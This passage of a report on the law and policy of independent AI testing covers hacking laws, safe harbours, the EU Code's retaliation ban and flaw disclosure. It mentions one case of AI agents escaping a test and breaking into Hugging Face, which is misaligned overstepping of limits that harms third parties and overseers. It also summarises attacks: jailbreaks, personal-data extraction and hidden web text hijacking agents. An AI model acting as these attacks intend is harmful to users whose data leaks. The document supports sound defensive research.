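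The UK also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. A person has a defence if obtaining the data was justified in the public interest. The US has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, but the GDPR may still affect an American tester who works for a European institution.

### Three tests compared

Suppose one researcher wants to know whether a model judges job applicants by their names. He writes 200 CVs, gives each one ten different names, and sends all 2,000 versions through the API. Another researcher uses a role-play to make a chatbot advise a diabetic to stop taking insulin. The third is the woman from the earlier example, whose script sent a chatbot 4,000 requests and produced the private details of sixty real people. Their approximate positions are as follows:

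| | Bias test | Jailbreak for medical advice | Extraction of personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's terms | Often permitted through the API | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Low risk | Probably low, but unsettled | Higher if the data came from a private part of the system |
| Section 1201 | Does not appear to apply | Unlikely to apply, in the Copyright Office's view | Unlikely to apply to prompts alone |
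| Justice Department's protection for security research | Doubtful | Doubtful | Likely if she took care to avoid harm |
| EU hacking offences | Low risk | Probably low | Higher if she got past a security measure |
| Data protection law | Does not apply to invented applicants | Does not apply if the patient is invented | Applies in the EU and UK |

Small changes to a test can change the legal risk. If the first researcher ran his script on the consumer chatbot instead of the API, he might breach a ban on automated use. If he used real applicants' CVs, he would have to comply with data protection law. The second researcher's risk would rise if he attacked an agent connected to a hospital's records, because a successful jailbreak might expose a real patient's file.

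The third researcher's legal position depends partly on where the model got the addresses, which she may not know. If the model memorised them during training, the provider itself put them into the product and she has not entered anyone's files. If the model fetched them from documents that another customer uploaded, her test looks much more like a conventional break-in. She would reduce the risk in both cases by stopping early. Three confirmed addresses would have been enough to report the leak, although sixty make a stronger paper.

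In many countries it is a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, including realistic AI-generated ones. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce them may commit this crime if it does. The provider's permission would not by itself make the images legal.

### Why research on bias has less protection

The Justice Department's policy, the American copyright exemption and Portugal's exception all protect people who look for security flaws. A model that gives women lower salary recommendations than men may have no such flaw, even if it harms more people than a model that reveals a password, so these protections may not cover someone who tests it for bias.

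Under the Justice Department's definition, jailbreak tests involving malware have a better claim to protection than those involving financial advice. This difference is hard to defend on technical grounds. The Copyright Office cited a study that tried jailbreaks in 13 forbidden areas, including malware, hate speech and financial advice, using much the same methods in all of them. The Office found enough in common to treat trustworthiness research as one category, though it then refused the exemption.

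NTIA had asked the Office to interpret the existing security exemption as covering some of this research, arguing that a biased or discriminatory output may itself be a security flaw. The Office declined because nobody had formally asked to extend that exemption, the evidence concerned different activities, and the exemption requires either a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, neither of which a person testing ChatGPT without permission has.

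The same gap affects the sharing of findings after a test. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that a 2015 US law shielded organisations from liability when they shared information for cybersecurity purposes, but that there was no clear equivalent for information about bias or bad advice. Companies' vulnerability reporting policies also tend to omit these subjects. In late 2025 HackerOne wrote that the US government had still not acted to protect wider research on AI trustworthiness. A framework that HackerOne (2026) published in January applies only to companies that adopt it.

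A broader legal exemption would have drawbacks. People disagree about which outputs are harmful, and almost anyone who misuses a model could claim to be studying its behaviour. Security researchers look for weaknesses that someone can fix, so their work is fairly easy to recognise. A workable rule for other research would probably have to depend more on how testers behaved, such as how much data they kept and whether they avoided harm, than on the kind of flaw they were looking for.

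Researchers who study bias with ordinary prompts need less legal protection, because they rarely come close to breaking a hacking law. The gap in protection matters more for those who have to use jailbreaks or attack connected tools to find harmful behaviour that is not a security flaw.

### Retaliation and the fear of it

Much of the published evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. In the best-documented case, the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce pictures closely resembling scenes and characters from films. After he first reported his results, Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts to finish the work and lost those too, without a refund. The company also changed its terms to warn that people who used the service to try to infringe copyright might face "legal action" or a permanent ban.

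The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it. Midjourney could also have banned Southen for generating images that infringed copyright, which it would have had reason to stop any user from doing. The warning in its terms applied to every user. The Copyright Office found no sign that Midjourney had threatened Southen with a claim under section 1201, and he completed the project.

Account suspensions by the Chinese company Baidu look less like retaliation. Researchers testing jailbreaks on several chatbots found that repeated failed attempts on Baidu's Ernie led to suspension. They ran only a small experiment on Ernie and left it out of their main study, partly because of the suspensions and partly because it was designed for Chinese. The suspensions limited what they could learn, but nothing in the Office's description suggests that Baidu knew or cared who they were.

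Lawsuits are harder to find. Longpre and colleagues cite the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI told the court that the newspaper's attempts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles amounted to hacking. That argument may worry researchers who use similar prompts, but OpenAI made it while defending itself in court, and it had not sued anyone for testing.

In 2023 the social media platform X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published critical research about it, partly over how the group had collected data. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year and concluded that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. The group won at that stage, but it still had to pay for lawyers. Longpre and colleagues fear that AI companies could respond to critical research in the same way. They point out that these companies have more control than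 social networks do, because users need accounts and nobody else can see the model's answers.

#### How many researchers hold back?

Most of the evidence on deterrence comes from researchers' own statements. In the informal conversations that Longpre and colleagues summarise, researchers described studying text instead of more provocative images, avoiding models with tools, and sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many said they had waited to see what happened to others before starting.

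The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) took the large number of signatures on an open letter calling for protection as a sign that deterrence was likely. The signatures are good evidence that researchers were worried, but people can sign such a letter even if the danger has never affected their own work.

NTIA accepted academics' statements that section 1201 discouraged them, independently of the risk of losing an account. The Copyright Office called the statements vague and noted that the academics had named no project that anyone had abandoned because of that law. It also listed several jailbreak studies that had gone ahead on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without apparent trouble.

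The Office was right to ask for an example, because it could grant an exemption only for harm caused by section 1201. But the successful studies are weak evidence about deterrence in general. Researchers who drop an idea after reading the terms of service publish nothing about it, so the record contains only the projects that went ahead. One indirect sign of deterrence is that researchers have concentrated on models they can download. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to researchers being able to test such models without risking an account, although downloadable models also offer deeper technical access, which would attract researchers anyway.

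Measuring deterrence properly would require asking a representative group of researchers which projects they had considered, which they had dropped, and why. The survey should separate fear of a lawsuit from fear of suspension, because a change in the law would not address fear of suspension.

#### The providers' position

Providers have reasons to enforce their rules that are unrelated to critics. Each answer uses computing power, and rate limits stop one customer from using up capacity that others need. For this reason, the Copyright Office had "significant reservations" about letting people circumvent controls on somebody else's servers. It thought the cost of heavy unauthorised use could affect companies' ability to offer free or cheap services.

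Automated systems will suspend some honest testers, even at a company that welcomes criticism, because a tester's records can look like a criminal's. These mistakes would be easier to distinguish from retaliation if companies gave a reason for each suspension and recorded whether the person had recently published or reported a flaw.

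## What does a safe harbour promise, and whom does it cover?

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to use hacking law against people who test its products in good faith. It does not change the law itself. Software companies have made such promises for years. AI companies' promises differ in whether they cover more than security flaws, whether they protect testers from losing their accounts as well as from legal action, and who decides whether a tester acted in good faith.

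### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour: a company would not sue or threaten anyone whose good-faith research followed its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up any claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

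A company's statement that research is authorised may protect researchers more than its promise not to sue. American hacking law depends on authorisation, so a prosecutor would find it harder to prosecute a test as hacking if the company had publicly approved it. But a company can waive only its own civil claims. Longpre and colleagues accept that the company's promise gives no immunity from prosecution, for example if a test produces an illegal image.

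The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which matters because a company that never sues anyone can still close accounts. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, even if the results might hurt its interests. It would also let suspended researchers appeal, and would restore accounts it had wrongly closed.

Both promises would cover research into any undesirable behaviour, including output that the usage policy forbids. In return, researchers would test only the systems named in the rules, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete every copy. The woman whose script collected the details of sixty people would have a weak claim to protection under these rules, because she let it run all night without checking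 whether the first addresses were real.

#### Judging good faith afterwards

Longpre and colleagues would judge good faith after the research, by what the researcher did rather than who she is. Protection would cover a hobbyist who reported a leak and deleted the data, but not a professor who sold the data. They took this approach from an earlier proposal to protect research on social media.

They consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, both Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. A researcher whose findings embarrassed either company could not rely on its promise, because the company could decide afterwards that she had never qualified. If the company did not have the last word, she could defend her conduct in court, although she would still have to pay for a lawyer.

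Judging an evaluator's conduct afterwards works better for lawsuits, which usually take months to prepare, than for account suspensions, which an automated system can impose within minutes. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest two ways of bringing in independent reviewers.

One option is to let trusted bodies such as universities approve researchers in advance and give them API keys that the provider can trace to the university. The university would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan already acts as such an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could choose only a few partners and exclude its critics. Hobbyists might also find no institution willing to vouch for them.

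The other option is a transparent appeals process for suspended users, ideally with independent reviewers. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they studied: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Appeals could also take a lot of staff time. Suppose a provider suspends 1,000 accounts in a month for repeated jailbreak attempts, and 20 of them belong to researchers. If everyone appeals and each review takes an hour, the provider spends 1,000 hours finding the 20 researchers. Keys issued by universities would have identified many of those researchers before the suspension.

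### The open letter and the companies' responses

The researchers published an open letter with their paper, and Stanford HAI reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed it. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's requests for a legal safe harbour and for independent review of access applications. The safe harbour would cover research on safety, security and trustworthiness that followed established disclosure rules. Companies would have independent reviewers assess researchers' applications for access, which the signatories hoped would prevent "counterproductive account suspensions" and stop companies from choosing their own evaluators.

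According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI read an early draft of their proposal and, before the letter came out, extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if the tester disclosed the results properly, but made no explicit legal promise. After the paper appeared, Anthropic began paying for universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as biological weapons. These jailbreaks defeat a model's safeguards across many forbidden questions. Neither Cohere's rules nor Anthropic's payments have a documented link to the proposal.

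OpenAI has since widened the range of flaws it pays for. In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities, such as hidden text on a website that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information (OpenAI, 2026). Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The programme also accepts reports of ways to evade a suspension, but it excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns.

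According to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic uses HackerOne to invite submissions of universal jailbreaks that work on released systems with its stronger safeguards.

A bounty and a safe harbour can cover different flaws. As of July 2024, the rules of OpenAI's older bug bounty excluded jailbreaks from payment and directed people who found them to a separate form, but extended safe harbour to "model issues research". A researcher who read only the list of exclusions could wrongly conclude that she had no protection. She could also wrongly assume that the new safety bounty protects any work it may reward, since OpenAI's announcement of that bounty describes the possible rewards without mentioning legal protection.

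Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) leaves more doubt about which testing it protects. It promises not to take legal action against people who follow it in good faith, but it excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the vulnerabilities it covers. Anthropic nevertheless invites people to report jailbreaks to a separate email address. Someone who does so cannot be sure that the safe harbour applies to the testing behind the report. Anthropic alone still decides whether that person acted in good faith.

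Both companies still prefer testers they have chosen. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI selects its network of outside red teamers through applications and commissions their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI thus gets expert help without having to protect people it has not vetted.

### HackerOne's standard promise

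HackerOne published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 so that companies would not each have to write their own. It covers testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", as long as the tester tries to avoid harm and uses the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. A researcher who tests a model for bias against job applicants should therefore qualify, even without finding a security flaw.

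A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue a good-faith researcher or report her to others for her research, even if it bypasses the company's technical protections. The company also exempts her, "on a limited basis", from terms of service that would interfere with the work. She may lose this protection if she withholds findings until the company pays, damages systems unnecessarily, extracts sensitive data or copies the AI system to build a competing product.

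The statement does not mention account suspension. A researcher could argue that a company cannot fairly close her account for breaking a term it has exempted her from. But she would be inferring this from the exemption, and the company could reply that it promised only not to take legal action.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide to the framework, says that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to best practice in the field. The guide also says that a company should not withdraw protection retroactively. These are good rules, but they appear in the guide and not in the statement that companies adopt, so it is uncertain how firmly they bind a company in a dispute.

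The statement also covers research only if the tester reports it to the company while the company's programme is active. This condition makes sense for flaws, but a researcher who runs 2,000 tests and finds none may not think to report anything. To be safe, she should report that result too.

Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older one for security research is on by default in new programmes. Once a company has opted in, only HackerOne's staff can switch the AI safe harbour off, which makes a hasty withdrawal less likely. Adopting it does not add any systems to a programme, so a company that accepts reports only about its website could display the badge without protecting tests of its chatbot. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbour. HackerOne earns money from companies that run such programmes,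 so it benefits commercially as the programmes spread.

The following table compares the framework with three providers' promises:

| Promise | Flaws covered | Does it cover suspension? | Who decides good faith? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's AI framework (2026) | Flaws, vulnerabilities and unintended outcomes | Not expressly | Both sides, according to HackerOne's guide |
| OpenAI's bug bounty rules (July 2024) | Security flaws and "model issues research" | Unclear | Not clearly stated, but threats and extortion remove protection |
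| Anthropic's disclosure policy (February 2025) | Security flaws in its websites and apps, normally not tests of its models | Not mentioned | Anthropic alone |
| Meta's policy, as Longpre and colleagues described it (2024) | Traditional security flaws | No, Meta could revoke access | Meta alone |

Other companies' promises also tend to stop at security. For example, IBM (2025) defines good-faith research as testing or investigating a security flaw.

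### The Code's ban on retaliation

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's Code goes further than these promises in one respect, because it clearly covers account suspension. A signatory may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. A signatory would therefore break the Code by closing an evaluator's account to punish her for a critical paper, or by suing her over it.

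Evaluators must meet five conditions to keep this protection. The cases below are hypothetical, and the Code itself gives no examples:

| Condition | Probably protected | Probably not protected |
|---|---|---|
| Do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the signatory expressly permits it | A script stays within the agreed rate limit but triggers an unexpected crash | An evaluator floods the model with requests to see when it fails |
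| Do not intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law | A prompt unexpectedly brings up a customer's file, and the evaluator keeps only the proof she needs | After seeing one file, she collects hundreds more and passes them to colleagues |
| Do not intentionally use the access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security | An evaluator counts how many questions about a virus a helpful-only version answers, and stores the answers securely | He follows the answers to grow the virus |
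| Do not use findings to threaten anyone | An evaluator tells the company that she will publish on the date its policy allows | She demands 50,000 euros to keep quiet |
| Follow the signatory's public disclosure procedure | An evaluator reports a jailbreak, waits for the agreed period and then publishes | He posts it online an hour after finding it |

The first three conditions depend on intention, so an evaluator should not lose her protection because of an accident. A test plan written in advance would help her prove what she intended.

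The second part of the data condition requires an evaluator who comes across confidential user data to collect only what is necessary, not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows. Read literally, "user data" does not cover people who have never used the model, even though the model can reproduce personal details such as their addresses from its training data. The evaluator must still respect these people's rights under the GDPR.

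The condition on public safety could cause more disputes. A provider might argue that getting detailed answers about a virus from a model is itself a significant risk. That reading would make little sense for normal testing, because under the same measure signatories are supposed to give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who keeps the answers secure should therefore be protected. Protection probably should not extend to an evaluator who lets an AI agent attack a real company's server when a copy would have been enough for the test.

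An evaluator's agent might escape from a closed test and attack a third party, as OpenAI's own agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The provider probably could not retaliate against the evaluator, because she did not intend the attack, but the victim could still sue.

The condition on threats allows some firm language. An evaluator can tell a company "Repair this by 1 March or I will publish" if 1 March is the agreed date, because the Code does not count disclosure under policies and timelines agreed in advance as coercion.

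The last condition gives the provider the most influence, because the provider writes the procedure. The Code requires only that the procedure normally not delay publication by more than 30 business days. A provider could add other demands, such as a particular form or a full set of logs, and claim that an evaluator who missed one had lost her protection. The rule that signatories interpret the Code in light of its purpose would count against denying protection over a trivial mistake.

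The ban mentions only legal and technical retaliation, so it may not cover other forms of pressure. Cancelling a research grant to the evaluator's university, for example, would be neither. Refusing to renew her access after a critical report is a less clear case. It has the same effect as suspending her account, but the provider could say that it chose a different evaluator for the next model.

#### Selected evaluators or anyone independent?

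The ban protects "the independent external evaluators", but the Code does not specify whether this means only evaluators a signatory has admitted under Measure 3.5 or everyone who tests a model independently. A doctoral student with an ordinary account would be protected only under the broader reading.

The glossary supports the wider reading because it defines "independent external" by a person's freedom from the provider's control and does not mention selection, so the student may meet the definition as well as any laboratory does. The measure also lists support for independent researchers among its examples of monitoring methods, and the Code's rule of interpretation favours readings that help to reveal systemic risks.

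The narrower reading fits the text better. The two paragraphs before the ban explain how signatories give evaluators access and select them from applications, so "the" in the ban most naturally refers to those evaluators. The third condition also mentions "their access". The paragraph containing the ban also restricts what signatories may do with evaluators' results. If anyone who tests independently counted as an evaluator, a provider would have to apply those restrictions to many customers whom it could not distinguish from ordinary users.

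Both readings are inferences from the wording. Until the AI Office gives guidance, an unaffiliated researcher would be unwise to rely on the wider one.

If the narrower reading is right, the safe harbour leaves out three groups. The first is people who applied for access, were refused and then tested the model anyway with an ordinary account. The second is evaluators whom the provider appoints only for the assessment before release, since Appendix 3.5 does not itself ban retaliation. The third is anyone testing a "similarly safe or safer" model, because the signatory does not have to give evaluators access to it.

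#### What can an evaluator do if a signatory retaliates?

Suppose a provider that has signed the Code closes an evaluator's account the day after she publishes a critical report. She could tell the AI Office, which can question the provider. The provider could lose the legal advantages of following the Code, but she would not necessarily get her account back.

Measure 3.5 creates no complaints procedure for evaluators and does not specify who decides whether an evaluator met the five conditions. The provider will make that judgement first, though the AI Office could disagree. The experts who chaired the drafting recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office for whistleblowers, with response times and the option of anonymity. An evaluator who suffers retaliation would need a similar channel.

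It is uncertain whether an evaluator could enforce the provider's promise not to sue her. She is not a party to the Code, so a direct claim against the provider would probably be difficult. Her position may be better if the provider sues first, because she could cite its public promise in her defence, though how much weight that carried would depend on national law. She would be safer if the promise were written into her access agreement before she started testing, since she could then rely on an ordinary contract.

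#### Prosecutors, other companies and providers that have not signed

The Code does not bind prosecutors. An evaluator who stays within the access a signatory gave her can show that the signatory authorised her work, which should rebut most accusations of hacking. But the ban on retaliation does not itself declare any testing authorised, so even on the wider reading it would give the doctoral student less help against a prosecutor than the 2024 proposal would.

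The ban applies only to signatories, so it does not bind Meta, customers whose data the evaluator exposes, or a company whose server her agent damages. A cloud company that hosts a signatory's model could suspend her under its own terms. HackerOne's statement has the same limit and says that third parties "are not bound".

### Proposals for legislation

A law could protect researchers from every company and from prosecutors. Stanford HAI argued in February 2025 that policymakers should require safe harbours if AI companies did not adopt them voluntarily. It pointed out that the EU had already mandated protection for independent research on social media platforms.

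Recent American state AI bills focus on the companies. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) examined ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. Disclose.io, which promotes standard safe-harbour wording, found that none of the ten creates liability for researchers or a safe harbour for good-faith security research.

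The review mainly concerns people who use an AI model to test something else, such as a security specialist who asks a chatbot to interpret a scan of a client's network. Most of the bills require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that cause mass casualties or enormous damage, harm that no ordinary test would cause. Disclose.io still expects developers to refuse more borderline requests, because they now have a documented duty to reduce the risk. It labels this an inference and notes that developers were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

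Michigan's bill would cover an attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the system's owner had agreed to it. California and several other states refer to attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That wording excludes an attack in which a specialist directs each step, but not necessarily an automated scan that runs overnight with the client's permission.

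Under Connecticut law, an act is a cyberattack only if it impairs data or a system and the person responsible lacked permission for the access or exceeded it. A test that the owner has approved is therefore not a cyberattack, and Disclose.io recommends the definition to other states. But the definition only excludes approved tests from the risk that developers must plan for. A developer could still treat the specialist's requests as misuse and suspend her account, which a safe harbour would forbid.

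The definition gives even less protection to someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to study the chatbot itself. She usually has no signed permission, and the dispute is over whether the provider authorised her test. Her best argument under Connecticut's wording would be that a jailbreak that only produces text does not impair any data or system.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not research on AI safety. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, cited in HackerOne's guide, called on the Copyright Office to extend its security exemption to AI safety. The Office refused the wider exemption in 2024. Its exemptions concern only section 1201, so Congress would have to act to protect researchers from other claims. Longpre and colleagues think that a guaranteed safe harbour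 from criminal liability may require a statute, though a policy like the Justice Department's could give some protection sooner.

### Would attackers call themselves researchers?

The main objection to all these schemes is that criminals would claim to be doing research. If a provider closed a fraudster's account, he could say he had only been testing its safeguards.

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not protect someone who misused a model and merely claimed to be a researcher. To be protected, that person would have to show that they had obeyed the law, followed the disclosure rules and avoided harm. The company could still sue them if they sold stolen data or never reported the flaw. Longpre and colleagues therefore argue that this kind of safe harbour would enable no more misuse than already occurs.

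This reply is convincing for lawsuits and repairable harms. The risk of being sued for breach of contract deters few criminals, so a promise not to sue honest testers does little to help criminals. And a researcher who wrongly receives a refund while testing a shop's chatbot can pay it back.

A safe harbour is weaker for account suspensions. A provider that sees an attack in progress has to decide whether to suspend the account before it can know whether the person will report anything. If it waits whenever someone claims to be a researcher, it gives attackers more time. Longpre and colleagues concede that a company may need to review exemptions in advance, or at least when someone disputes a suspension. Advance review means judging people partly by who they are, which the proposed legal safe harbour was meant to avoid.

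Biological testing exposes another weakness of safe harbours. Suppose a man finds five jailbreaks that make a model explain how to produce a dangerous virus. He reports one, following the required procedure, but keeps the other four and the model's answers to himself. He would appear to qualify for protection. Even if someone later discovered what he had kept, withdrawing his protection would not stop him from knowing how to produce the virus.

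OpenAI deals with this risk by choosing the testers. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Vetting is reasonable when a successful test result is dangerous, but it also lets the company control who looks for the most serious flaws in its models, and an applicant without a well-known employer may struggle to get in. An independent body could do the vetting instead, as Longpre and colleagues propose for research access in general.

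Safe harbours for cyber testing need to distinguish between targets. A researcher who asks a model to attack a copy of a network on her own computer puts nobody else at risk, so rules about her conduct can work well. If she points the model at a stranger's network, she may do damage before anyone can judge her good faith. The AI provider has no right to consent on the stranger's behalf, so she needs the network owner's permission, whatever the provider has promised.

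## How should a flaw be reported, and when may it be published?

A safe harbour usually protects testers only if they report what they find and wait a while before publishing it. Software companies and security researchers developed rules for such reports over decades, and AI companies have borrowed many of them. But a flaw in a model can be harder to confirm and repair than a software bug, and people may disagree about whether it is a flaw.

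### Coordinated disclosure in software

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, and both sides keep to a timetable. For example, a researcher who finds a bug in a web browser sends its maker a private report with steps to reproduce it. The maker confirms the bug, decides how urgent it is and sends users a fix. The researcher then publishes her findings. By custom, she can also publish after 90 days if the maker has done nothing, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

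Shared tools make software bugs easier to report. Many bugs receive a CVE ID, a number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so everyone knows which bug a warning concerns. A common scoring system rates their severity. If a bug affects several companies' products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all. AI companies use the same tools for their ordinary software. For example, OpenAI reserves a CVE ID for a vulnerability, shares it with the person who reported the problem, and credits that person on publication if asked.

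### Why flaws in models are different

A software bug usually appears whenever someone follows the steps that trigger it, but a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works once in 20 attempts on average, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing and may dismiss the report, even though an attacker can keep trying until it works. The engineer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

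Many flaws also have no clean fix. Providers can't remove a model's tendency to flatter users by correcting one line of code, as a programmer sometimes can with a browser bug. They can retrain the model or add a filter, but either may cause new problems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a filter that blocks one reported way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. Blocking one technique may leave many others. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques.

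The same flaw may affect several companies' models. If a researcher tells only one company and publishes once that company has fixed the flaw, the others are exposed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. A researcher might need a day or more to fill in the forms of a dozen organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

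People also disagree about what counts as a flaw in an AI model. Almost everyone thinks a browser should not let strangers read saved passwords. But if a chatbot refuses to discuss drug overdoses, a parent may find it safe and a nurse may find it useless.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a disagreement over one report kept a leading model off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called US officials about this on the evening of 11 June. The next day the government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July.

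Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its tests, less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. The two sides could accept Amazon's results and still disagree about their importance.

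Anthropic said at first that the government had given it only verbal evidence. A written report with the exact prompts would have let the company test the claim sooner, though it would not have settled how serious the problem was.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help hackers, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily criminals could learn the technique. The combined rating runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0, whatever its other scores. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software vulnerability, would have been serious in December 2021 but would rate 0 today, because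 every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Under this scale, publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity, because criminals can learn the technique more easily. The scale may make disputes more precise, but a company that applies it to its own model is still judging itself. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed an independent panel to adjudicate such disputes.

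### A standard report and a coordination centre

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors, proposed a common system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise what its standard report would contain:

- the system involved
- the relevant dates and times
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
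- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first
- for bad output, statistics on how often it appears in response to relevant prompts

A report in this form might state that the chatbot recommended a lower salary for the woman than for the man in 124 of 200 pairs of otherwise identical CVs, rather than just calling the chatbot sexist. The time of the test is useful because the tester often cannot tell which version of the model she used, but the provider can look it up from the time.

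The proposal also includes rules of conduct for testers, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) lists as doing no harm to users, safeguarding privacy and reporting responsibly. Providers would protect testers who followed the rules and replace the usual email address with a reporting page, where a tester could remain anonymous and still discuss the flaw with the company. They would also offer "flaw bounties" for safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security holes.

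The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including companies that build on the model. Stanford HAI describes it as a public clearinghouse of known flaws and developers' efforts to address them. The centre would save researchers a lot of work, but it would also attract thieves if it stored details of unfixed flaws.

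#### FLARE-AI

Several of the same researchers launched FLARE-AI, a reporting website based on these ideas, on 1 July 2026. Before building it, they surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had four required fields, while a form from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had up to 20. Recipients said they needed to know whether a reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for this.

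FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the site directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence. Other reporters fill in six compulsory fields and can complete up to 30. The site turns the answers into a standard machine-readable file. Reporters can download the file without giving their names, or choose organisations to receive it. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the reports, which reduces the risk of theft.

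FLARE-AI is a working demonstration, not yet the coordination centre that the 2025 paper proposed. At launch, Zhu and colleagues wrote that only a few organisations received reports directly. Reports can go to CERT/CC, whose specialists review them and can contact all the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue CVE IDs. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found, and their comments improved the form. These trials do not show whether the site leads to more reports or faster repairs, which its makers leave to future research. FLARE-AI does not format reports for regulators such as the AI Office.

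A bill in the US House of Representatives would set up something similar by directing NIST, the US standards agency, to create a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

### The Code's 30 business days

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's Code requires a signatory's public disclosure procedure to specify that the company cannot delay or block publication of evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. A longer delay is allowed if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

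An evaluator who reports a flaw on Monday 1 June 2026 can publish from Monday 13 July, 30 business days later, ignoring public holidays. Under the 90-day custom in software, she would wait until 30 August, almost seven weeks longer. Models are often harder to repair than software, but a provider can sometimes add a filter quickly. Anthropic had its new filter for Fable 5 ready within three weeks of the government's order, though it was working under unusual pressure. Retraining a model could easily take longer than 30 business days, but the provider does not have to fix the flaw by then, because the limit applies only to the delay in publication.

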